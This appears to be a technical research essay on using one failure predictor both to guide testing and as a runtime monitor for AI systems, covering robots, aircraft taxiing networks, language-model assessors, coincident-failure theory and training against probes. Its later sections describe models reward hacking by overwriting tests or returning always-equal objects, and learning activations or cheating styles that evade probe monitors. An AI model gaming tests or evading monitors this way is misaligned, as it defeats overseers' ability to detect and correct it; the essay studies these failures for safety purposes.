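Unlike SelfOracle, this detector depends on the system under test, because it uses the robot's embeddings. It can therefore make different predictions for two control networks given the same images.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the predictions on two control networks that had learned to pick up objects. They ran each network on a real robot at least 20 times in each of 12 altered conditions, for more than 500 trials in total. The average gap between predicted and measured success rates was 0.10 for one network and 0.19 for the other. With 20 trials, the measured rate for a robot that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 0.11, so chance could explain most of the first gap but probably not all of the second.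 The predicted rankings of the conditions were also fairly accurate, with rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

These predictions can be useful because people's guesses are often wrong. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt one network's performance much more than having a person stand nearby. The height change cut the success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference. People might have expected the robot to cope with a table a few centimetres higher or lower, because the training data contained objects in many positions.

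The researchers then used the predictions to decide what new training data to collect. They recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance and trained the network further on a mix of old and new data. Success rates rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold in other lighting and background conditions for which the researchers had collected no data. Since data from one condition helped in others, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from using the predictions to choose conditions. A comparison network trained on three randomly chosen conditions would have helped settle this.

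RoboART's accuracy is weak evidence of how well its detector would work as an alarm. Majumdar and colleagues set the detector's threshold τ so that the share of images it flagged in ordinary conditions matched the robot's failure rate there. Both networks succeeded about 65% of the time, so the detector flags about 35% of ordinary images. An operator who used the same threshold for alarms would interrupt more than a third of ordinary runs.

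The formula also gives the correct success rate whenever the number of flags matches the number of failures. Suppose a robot fails in 50 of 100 runs and the detector flags the other 50. The predicted success rate of 50% is correct, but the detector has caught no failures.

Majumdar and colleagues also ran the detector on real images taken at the start of their trials, which is closer to runtime monitoring. The average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, estimated from about 20 images per condition rather than 100. They again compared only the overall rates for each condition, so the detector's recall on individual runs is unknown. The detector would also miss any change that a camera can't show, such as a heavier object.

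### Passing test results to an aircraft's monitor

In aerospace, researchers have proposed running the tests first and then building a monitor from the results. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) did this with VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that contain neural networks. Their example was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a wing camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway centreline.

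They simulated 500 taxi runs with varied weather, times of day and starting positions, and labelled each moment as safe or unsafe based on whether the aircraft would stay close enough to the centreline a few steps later. Looking ahead gives the monitor time to act before the aircraft leaves the runway. They then trained a decision tree on this data. The tree applies a short series of tests to the conditions, then either lets TaxiNet steer or switches to a safer controller. They weighted the training so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous moments, even though it would raise more false alarms.

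The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway and caused TaxiNet to make errors. With this monitor running, the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline. Changing the alarm threshold could not have fixed this, because the monitor had no information about skid marks. Torfah and colleagues trained a second monitor with that information, and it switched to the safer controller after ten time steps on a marked stretch.

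Testing is still useful after adding a monitor, because tests of TaxiNet alone show where it fails, while tests of the combined system show which failures still occur with the monitor running. VerifAI can search the combined system for such cases, but its search methods are separate from the decision tree, so offline evaluation and runtime monitoring share test results but not a predictor. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the monitors with example runs and don't report their recall or false positive rates.

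NASA researchers have come closer to using one model for both jobs. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), He, Schumann and Yu proposed a process that passes thresholds, safe regions and risk maps from an existing testing tool, SYSAI, to an existing monitoring tool, R2U2. SYSAI builds a statistical model of where a system is safe and uses it to choose the next tests, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. It updates the model with each result. R2U2 runs on board the aircraft and checks rules about its sensor readings. For example, it can raise an alarm if the aircraft points too far from the runway's direction for more than ten seconds.

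The best example is dirt on the camera lens. He and colleagues took another network that steers an aircraft along a runway and simulated dirt as a black square at different positions in the camera image. The square was harmless in many positions and caused failures mainly near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel. They used SYSAI to map these dangerous areas. On board, ordinary software detects a blocked part of the image and compares its position with the map. The monitor adds up the risk, applies a threshold and checks that the blockage persists. A simpler monitor that reacted to any dirt above a certain size would raise many needless alarms.

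In a later paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), He and Schumann add a second steering network. They found that the first network performed better overall but that the second was less sensitive to dirt. When dirt appears in one of the first network's dangerous areas, the monitor switches to the second. The same analysis produced other rules, including one that permits automatic taxiing only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., because SYSAI also found that the aircraft's afternoon shadow caused failures.

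SYSAI's model can describe an irregular safe region, but on the aircraft R2U2 checks simpler shapes such as ellipses, which are fast to evaluate. An ellipse may include some unsafe starting positions or exclude some safe ones, so developers have to measure its accuracy separately from the model's. Neither paper reports how often the alarms were correct. The papers show that developers can transfer test results to a monitor in a form that engineers can inspect, but not how much safer this makes the aircraft.

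### Rejecting questions before a language model answers

For language models, an assessor can do both jobs unchanged. Before release, it predicts which benchmark questions a model will get wrong. After release, it could reject questions the model will probably get wrong or send them to a person. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores a language model and its assessor as a pair, because a model that always fails would be perfectly predictable but useless.

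Their main measure is the accuracy-rejection curve. Let a(x) be the assessor's estimate of the chance that the model answers question x correctly. The system accepts a question if a(x) is at least t and otherwise rejects it. For each t, the curve plots two quantities:

- Rejection rate = questions with a(x) < t / all questions
- Accuracy = correct answers to accepted questions / accepted questions

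An operator who can tolerate errors in 5% of answers looks for the smallest rejection rate at which accuracy reaches 95%. The share of questions that the system still accepts at that rate is called the predictably valid region. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and the 40 questions that the assessor scores highest include 38 correct answers. The operator can accept 40% of questions at a 5% error tolerance. If the assessor's scores were random, accuracy would stay near 75% however many questions the system rejected.

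Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 assessors, which predicted the model's failures from the text of the question alone. They trained the assessors on the models' results from part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, and tested them on the rest. Most of the 492 pairs had an AUROC close to chance, and only a few came near 0.7.

The best pairs accepted many questions at a 20% error tolerance, but the accepted share fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero for tolerances below 5%. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, which is about the accuracy of the best model tested, and its assessor has an AUROC of 0.7. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the operator can accept these shares of questions:

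| Errors tolerated among accepted questions | Share of questions accepted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 82% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 5% | 3% |

The same assessor might still help guide a search for errors, because under the same assumptions errors would be far more common among the questions it scores lowest than in a random sample. A monitor with a strict error limit needs an assessor that is almost never wrong about the questions it accepts.

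Results were worse when Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the assessors to unfamiliar questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of reasoning tasks. The accepted shares were lower, and different pairs performed best. Developers who choose an assessor by its results on one benchmark may therefore not get the best one for their users' questions.

Unlike the driving and robot studies, PredictaBoard measures both prediction and rejection on the same trained assessors. But both measurements use benchmark questions, and nobody used the assessors to search for new failures. PredictaBoard suggests that future versions could test whether an assessor can help generate inputs that lead to a chosen result, which would be useful for red-teaming.

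Assessors may transfer better if they use broader descriptions of a task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model applies the rubrics to each question, and an assessor learns from the ratings to predict which questions the model being tested will get right. If a question requires level 4 logical reasoning and the tested model has reached only level 2, the assessor should predict a failure.

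Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models. Their assessors predicted results better than assessors based on text embeddings or on a fine-tuned language model, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. They propose using the predictions to choose which model should answer a question and to reject risky questions in advance. However, a live system would first need to rate each question with a language model, which takes longer than computing an embedding.

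### Probes on recorded runs and live traffic

Probes are good candidates for reuse because the same probe can run on stored test transcripts and live conversations. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an AI agent needs to call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, before its next step. On recorded runs that weren't in the training data, the agent failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those omissions. The paper also tests the probes on a second benchmark without retraining them or adjusting the thresholds, which is a stricter test than most monitors get. Both tests use stored data, though, and real users may give the agent quite different tasks.

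It is unclear whether any AI company has published results for one probe on both its test transcripts and its live traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares the two settings differently, by simulating the use of a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave and checking the forecasts against what happened after launch. The study covers several GPT-5 models and about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecasts rates of misbehaviour for a whole launch, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't show that a monitor can pick out the individual conversations that go wrong.

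A company that already uses probes in deployment, as Google does for Gemini, could make the missing comparison. It would run the same probe on its stored test transcripts and have people check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations from both testing and deployment. The unflagged samples would need to be large because the failures that the probe misses may be very rare among them.

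## Why a shared predictor misses the same failures twice

When testers use a predictor to find failures and developers repair what they find, most of the failures that remain are those the predictor scored low. If the same predictor then monitors the released system, it will miss those failures again, so its recall falls even though the predictor itself hasn't changed.

### Recall after repair

Suppose a monitor has recall R before any repairs, so a share R of failures score above its threshold and a share 1 − R score below it. Testers use the same predictor as a search guide, and developers repair a share a of the high-scoring failures. Some of these repairs may also happen to fix low-scoring failures, and b is the share of those that disappear. The monitor's recall on the repaired system is then

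R(1 − a) / (R(1 − a) + (1 − R)(1 − b))

If the system originally failed at rate p, the undetected failure rate is now

p(1 − R)(1 − b)

The second formula doesn't contain *a*, so developers can repair every high-scoring failure without changing how often a failure gets past the monitor, unless their repairs also fix failures that the predictor scored low.

Suppose the medicine assistant gives 1,000 dangerous doses in a million queries, and the monitor flags 900 of them. Developers repair 95% of the failures that the predictor scores highly and none of the others. The monitor then flags 45 of the remaining dangerous doses and misses 100, so its recall drops from 90% to 31%. The undetected failure rate is still 1 in 10,000 queries.

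Suppose testers had instead used an equally good search guide whose misses were unrelated to the monitor's. Developers would again repair 85.5% of all failures (95% of 90%), but this time they would also repair 85.5% of the failures that the monitor misses.

| Illustration, per million queries | Dangerous doses | Flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
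| Shared predictor, b = 0 | 145 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Shared predictor, b = 0.5 | 95 | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| Independent search guide | 145 | 130.5 | 14.5 | 90% |

The undetected failure rate with the independent guide is 0.0000145, about a seventh of the rate with the shared predictor, even though the assistant gives the same number of dangerous doses in both cases.

The result depends heavily on b. Recall falls whenever a is larger than b, and stays the same if repairs fix both kinds of failure equally well. b may be close to zero if developers add a rule for one drug, but it could be large if they retrain the assistant to check a patient's weight before giving any dose. The robot experiments by Majumdar and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since the extra training also helped in conditions that its data didn't cover. But they didn't measure whether the training fixed the failures that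 their detector missed, which is what b describes.

The search guide and the monitor also don't have to use the same threshold. If testers have the budget to check cases well below the monitor's threshold, they will find some of the failures it would miss, which raises b. Searches that run only the highest-scoring case out of thousands will find hardly any of these failures.

Repair is still worthwhile when b is zero, because it leaves fewer failures to block. In the illustration, it reduces the number of dangerous doses the monitor has to stop from 900 to 45. This also helps because alarms don't always prevent harm. If pharmacists wrongly dismissed 10% of the correct alarms, 190 dangerous doses per million queries would reach patients before the repairs (90 dismissed and 100 missed), compared with about 105 afterwards.

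However, pharmacists may dismiss more alarms after the repairs. With a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor would still raise about 10,000 false alarms per million queries. Only about one alarm in 220 would be correct after the repairs, compared with one in 12 before them.

### Estimating how often failures get past the monitor

A shared predictor also makes it harder to measure the undetected failure rate. Suppose the predictor accurately assigns a failure probability of 0.25 to 1% of inputs and 0.0001 to the other 99%. The monitor's threshold lies between these two values, so the monitor flags only the inputs that score 0.25. The system fails on about 0.26% of inputs, and the monitor misses failures on about 0.01% of inputs.

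A failure that the predictor misses has a low score, so only tests on low-scoring inputs can reveal it. With importance sampling, the share of tests that go to those inputs depends on how strongly testers favour high scores. Suppose 1% of inputs score 0.25 and the other 99% score 0.0001. If testers weight each input by the square root of its score, the two groups get total weights of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so 66% of tests go to low-scoring inputs. If they weight by the score itself, only 4% do.

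| How testers choose inputs | Share of tests on low-scoring inputs | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 99% | 30,000 |
| Weighted by the square root of the score | 66% | 45,000 |
| Weighted by the score | 4% | 790,000 |
| Highest score among 1,000 random inputs | 0.004% | 700 million |

Uesato and colleagues made the strength of this preference adjustable by weighting each case by its score raised to a power α, where α = 0.5 gives the square root. They suggest a smaller α when the predictor underestimates failure probabilities. The failures a monitor misses are often ones whose probability the predictor underestimated, which is a good argument for a smaller α when estimating the undetected failure rate.

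An estimate of the total failure rate can be accurate even when the estimate of the undetected rate is far off. Suppose low-scoring inputs fail three times as often as their scores predict. The undetected rate is then three times the predicted rate, but the total failure rate is only 8% higher than predicted, at 0.28% instead of 0.26%. If testers ran 10,000 tests weighted by the score, only about 380 would use low-scoring inputs. If none of those failed, the testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that low-scoring inputs fail less than 0.8% of the time, a limit nearly 80 times the predicted rate.

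Developers may also overestimate the monitor's recall if they measure it on the failures that testers found. If testers ran only high-scoring cases, every failure they found has a high score, and the monitor will seem to catch nearly all of them. To measure recall properly, developers need failures found without using the predictor, or a guided sample that includes enough low-scoring cases to reweight.

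Recall measured before a repair may not hold afterward. For the repaired medicine assistant, multiplying the new failure rate by the old miss rate gives 0.000145 × 0.1 = 0.0000145, which is right for an independent search guide but about seven times too low for a shared predictor. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) explains why this calculation is unreliable for any system with a checker, whether or not the checker uses machine learning. A checker's recall depends on which failures the system produces, so it is undefined until someone specifies the system. Averaging recall across different kinds of input can also give a wrong estimate. If the system fails most often on the kinds of input where recall is lowest, more failures will get past the checker than the average implies.

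### Coincident failures in independently written software

Software engineers faced a similar problem with N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most of the programs give. This costs roughly N times as much as writing one program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people are experimenting with the idea again. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

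Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate teams aren't enough to make failures independent. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

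The first term is the chance of a double failure if failures were independent. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Some inputs are almost always harder than others, so programs written by separate teams will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

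An experiment soon supported this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Each got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. The researchers then ran them all on a million more cases.

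Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistakes; several, for instance, forgot that three points can form a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may be worse at catching shared faults than unique ones. They also caution that they studied a single small problem and that their result doesn't show N-version programming to be useless.

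The same reasoning applies to failure predictors if θ is the chance that a newly trained predictor misses a given failure. Suppose 90% of the medicine assistant's failures are easy to predict, and a new predictor misses each of them 2% of the time. The other 10% are hard, and it misses each of them 82% of the time. On average a predictor misses 10% of failures, as before. Two separately trained predictors would miss 6.8% of failures in common, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Using one predictor to guide repairs and the other as the monitor would leave about 69 undetected failures per million queries, compared with 100 for a shared predictor and 14.5 in the table above.

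Sharing is the extreme case, because the predictor misses the same failures in both uses. But two separate predictors may each have fewer labelled failures to train on. In this illustration, a shared predictor would do as well as the separate pair if the extra training data raised its recall from 90% to about 93%. If the separate predictors' misses were independent, the shared predictor would need a recall of about 98.5%. Whether to share therefore depends partly on how much the separate predictors' misses would overlap.

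### Using different methods to find failures

Teams can also use deliberately different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities under methods A and B, the chance of a double failure is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and double failures are rarer than they would be if the failures were independent. This can't happen when both teams use the same method.

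Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same formulas to finding faults in a single program. This is closer to the problem of sharing a predictor, because a search guide and a monitor are two chances to find the same system's failures. Littlewood and colleagues proved that if two methods would each leave the same failure rate when applied twice, applying each once is better than applying either twice.

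They illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs, 27 of them by reading the code and 36 by running tests. The two methods had different weaknesses. Readers missed one fault only 15% of the time while testers missed it 94% of the time, and for another fault the figures were 81% and 28%. The researchers used these rates to calculate how many faults each pair of people would be expected to miss:

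| Who looks for faults | Missed in program 1 | Missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, a mixed pair of one reader and one tester missed fewer faults than it would have if their misses were independent. In the first, the covariance was slightly positive, but a mixed pair still did better than two people using the same method. The testers were worse than the readers on average, yet replacing the second reader with a tester reduced the number of missed faults. These calculations are based on 16 planted faults, so the exact percentages won't carry over to failure predictors, but they suggest that a monitor can benefit from a different kind of search guide even if that guide is somewhat less accurate.

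Two predictors with different designs may still miss similar failures if they learn from the same test results. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) analyses this effect for programs. Suppose half of all possible test suites would reveal a certain fault, and developers always repair the faults they find. Two programs with that fault will both keep it 25% of the time if they are tested on separately chosen suites, but 50% of the time if they are tested on the same suite. Similarly, if the collected failures include no queries about infants, every predictor trained on them may give such queries low failure scores.

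Popov and Littlewood also describe back-to-back testing, which closely matches the case where b is zero. Engineers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate only when the outputs differ, so they don't have to work out the correct answer to every test. But if both programs give the same wrong answer, nobody notices. In the worst case, where programs that fail together always give identical wrong answers, testing makes each program more reliable but doesn't improve the pair. Every repair fixes a failure that the other program would have exposed anyway, just as a shared predictor leads developers to repair failures that the monitor would have caught.

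In Popov and Littlewood's analysis, if tests are expensive to create but take little time to run, developers can do better by running all of them on both programs than by using separate tests for each. Similarly, developers with few failure labels may reasonably train both predictors on all of them, even though this makes the predictors more alike.

### A monitor's recall can fall without sharing

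The theory concerns averages over programs that teams might have written, and the variances and covariances are hard to estimate for a particular pair. A driving experiment provides more direct evidence that improving a system can lower its monitor's recall. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of the network during training. They paired each version with the same hand-written monitor, which used a laser scanner to detect obstacles and braked if a collision seemed likely.

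The researchers ran each version in 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed only the drives that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic and version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
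|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Ordinary traffic, version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, the extra training cut the car's crash rate without the monitor by 26% but raised its crash rate with the monitor by 18%. The monitored car also crashed more often with version 5 than with version 2 in the other three traffic settings. If the researchers had assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes, they would have underestimated version 5's monitored crash rate by 39%.

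In the setting with extra vehicles, training removed about 41% of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a is 0.41. Crashes that the monitor couldn't prevent became 18% more common, so b is −0.18. Under the medicine illustration's assumption that repairs never cause new failures, the undetected failure rate can at worst stay the same. When b is negative, that rate rises.

The experiment shows that a monitor can lose recall in this way, but it doesn't measure the effect of sharing a predictor, because the monitor wasn't learned and nobody used it to choose tests or training data. The cars were also very unsafe, crashing about once every one to three kilometres, and all five versions came from one training run. The fifth version made the monitored car safer than the first did in every setting. Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the problem can occur and don't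 claim to know how common it is.

### Refitting the predictor after repair

Developers could retrain the predictor on the repaired system before using it as a monitor. The monitor would then differ from the predictor that guided the tests, so it might not miss the same failures. If it caught 90% of the medicine assistant's remaining failures, the undetected failure rate would fall from 100 to 14.5 per million queries, the same as with an independent search guide. Catching even 66% would halve the rate to 50 per million.

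The main obstacle to refitting the predictor is finding enough failures to learn from. The repaired assistant gives a dangerous dose in about one of every 6,900 queries, so collecting 100 failures at random would mean checking around 690,000 answers, up from 100,000 before the repairs. Yang and colleagues point out that training a model to score rare failures is itself a rare-event problem for the same reason. Using the old predictor to find the failures would be faster, but it would mostly turn up the 45 per million that the old monitor already catches, and the refitted predictor needs examples of the 100 per million that the old monitor misses.

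Failures recorded before the repairs are plentiful but could mislead the new predictor. In the illustration, 90% of them are high-scoring, and targeted repairs have since made such failures 20 times rarer while leaving the others as common as before. A predictor trained on the old data would therefore still give its highest scores to cases that are now mostly safe. Learning from weaker versions' failures, as Uesato and colleagues did, works best when later versions fail on the same cases at a lower rate, but targeted repairs change which cases fail. Developers can reduce this problem by rerunning the old failures and relabelling those that the repaired system now handles correctly, although this doesn't supply any new examples of failure.

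More data may not help if the predictor lacks the information it needs, as the first TaxiNet monitor lacked information about skid marks. A medicine monitor that isn't given data on patients' kidney function can't learn which doses are dangerous for patients with kidney failure, no matter how often developers refit it.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose developers refit the predictor to 90% recall, use it to guide another round of tests and repairs, and release it without refitting it again. If they repair 95% of the high-scoring failures and none of the others, dangerous doses fall from 145 to 21 per million queries. But the monitor still misses the same 14.5 per million, so its recall falls back to 31%.

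## What happens when the system is trained against its predictor

Training a system on its predictor's scores can damage a monitor more than repairs do, because training can lower a failure's score without preventing the failure. In the medicine illustration, the monitor missed 100 dangerous doses per million queries. If training pushed the scores of the other 900 below the monitor's threshold without preventing those doses, the monitor would miss all 1,000. It would also raise fewer alarms, so the assistant would seem to have improved.

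This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) applies the law to probes, which may stop working as monitors once developers train against them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that even if most systems with low failure scores are safe, a system trained to have a low score may be no more likely to be safe than a system whose score is unknown.

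### How much pressure each use creates

Some uses of a failure score push the system much harder than others to lower its score without failing less.

| Use of the score | What the score decides | Pressure to lower the score without failing less |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing test cases | Which cases testers run | Very little, since testers observe the true outcomes |
| Choosing among versions | Which finished version developers release | Limited by the number of versions |
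| Retraining on failures found | Which confirmed failures enter the training data | Indirect, and may build up over many rounds |
| Training on the score | The reward or loss itself | The most |

When testers use the predictor's scores to choose test cases, they still run the system and record whether it fails. The system doesn't change during the search, so it can't learn behavior that the predictor scores wrongly.

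Choosing among versions relies on the score more heavily, because nobody checks the true outcome. MacDermott gives an example with AI models that are either aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended, or misaligned. Only 10% of the developers' training methods produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developers try methods at random and keep the first model that passes, the chance that it is aligned is

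(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Now suppose they train each model to pass the test, and a tiny change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Nearly every model will pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is probably still about 10%.

Choosing the lowest-scoring version can also favour versions with misleadingly low scores, but the effect is limited. If 1 in 1,000 versions fails often yet scores low, the chance of choosing one from a group of ten is at most 1%. Training, by contrast, can make thousands of small changes in whichever direction lowers the score. Selection becomes more like training if developers use each version's score to decide what to try next, as they often do.

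Selection also can't make up for a poor test. MacDermott notes that if 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selecting a model that passes raises the chance of getting an aligned one to only 2%.

Retraining on failures uses true outcomes as labels, so the system can satisfy the training only by no longer failing. But the predictor still determines which failures the testers find. If retraining lowers a failure's score without fixing it, the next search guided by the predictor will probably skip that case. Over many rounds, a growing share of the remaining failures could have low scores.

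### Using the score as a reward or a loss

Training on the score itself can take two forms. In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer y and receives a reward R(y), from which developers can subtract a penalty proportional to the failure score s(y). A basic method then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(R(y) − λ·s(y)) · ∇ log P(y)

where λ sets the size of the penalty and ∇ log P(y) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The score affects how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer, but the formula contains no information about how the score would change if the activations changed.

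When developers add the predictor's score s to the loss with coefficient λ, the update contains the term −λ·∇s. For a probe, this term depends on the probe's weights w, so it specifies how to change the model's activations to lower the score. The model could then get a lower score while producing the same harmful text with slightly different activations. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a literature review, calls this direct pressure and calls the effect of a reward penalty indirect pressure.

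Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) compared the two forms in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Their model, GPT-OSS-20B, could cheat on programming tests, for instance by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer. They trained a monitor on the model's activations as it read honest and cheating solutions written by another language model. GPT-OSS-20B almost never cheated at that stage, but it often did after ordinary reinforcement learning. The unchanged monitor then flagged every response labelled as cheating, with 14 false alarms among 553 responses.

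They then repeated the training with the monitor's scores included. When the scores reduced the reward, cheating stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the frozen monitor still flagged nearly all of a stored set of cheating responses. When the scores were part of the loss, the frozen monitor no longer flagged the stored responses by step 720. The text of these responses stayed the same, so the change must have been in the activations. This test can't show whether a model has also learned new ways to cheat.

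Reward penalties aren't always so harmless. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. When training penalised answers flagged by a probe, most runs still ended in cheating. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe had never detected. Later its activations also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's average score for the same text was 0.24 lower with the new activations than with the original model's.

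The rewards help explain why a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, while a flagged answer lost 3. Suppose a monitor makes random errors 10% of the time, and the model solves about 35% of the problems it attempts honestly. The average rewards are then

- Cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- Honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

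Honesty earns more reward than cheating as long as the monitor catches more than 75% of cheating. But a real monitor's errors follow patterns, so the model can find the kinds of cheating the monitor usually misses, and recall on the model's own answers can fall below 75%. In the experiments, simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

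Wong and colleagues also removed flagged answers from the training data without penalising them. This is the closest experiment to retraining on selected failures, although here the score decided which answers to leave out. The probe's scores on fixed text didn't drift, but the model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed. Larger penalties suppressed cheating better but were weakly associated with more drift in the scores.

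A probe can also become less reliable even when training works. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of cheating from earlier runs in the same environment. Training the model against it suppressed cheating in new runs, but the probe's scores on fixed text fell by 0.32. Developers who checked only the model's behaviour would have missed the damage to their monitor.

Reading the activations from a model that isn't being trained can stop the scores drifting. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Their probes scored the trained model's text using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. Goodfire, the company behind the work, says this keeps the model from learning to evade its monitors. It stops changes in the trained model's activations from affecting the reward,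 but the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy's activations don't reveal.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors initially, and the rest from corrections prompted by the probes. According to the literature review, the probes still worked as monitors on the trained model.

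### Frozen and updated probes

In September 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen published *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a study of what happens when developers keep refitting a probe during training. They used probe scores as the only signal to make models less harmful or more honest.

For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has little safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from a public collection, BeaverTails. For honesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B and examples in which models had been told to deceive. Each training step worked as follows:

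1. The current model answers 16 prompts, half of them from the harmful or dishonest group.
2. The probe gives each token in the answers a score z, where a positive score indicates harm or dishonesty.
3. The optimiser changes the model to reduce the loss max(0, 1 + z), which reaches zero when z is −1 or lower. A second term limits changes to the model's answers to ordinary instructions.
4. In the frozen condition, the probe stays the same. In the continuously updated condition, the researchers run the original labelled answers through the changed model and adjust the probe to its new activations.

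They also tested a third condition, in which they fitted a new probe from scratch after every step.

They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which uses another model to rate answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). They measured usefulness as the average score on general knowledge, maths and following instructions. From each run, they chose the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original model's usefulness. The table shows results for a single linear probe. Its harmfulness scores come from 40 new prompts, and its AUROCs come from new probes fitted to each finished model.

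| Condition | Mistral harmfulness | Llama harmfulness | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated probe | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| New probe after every step | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

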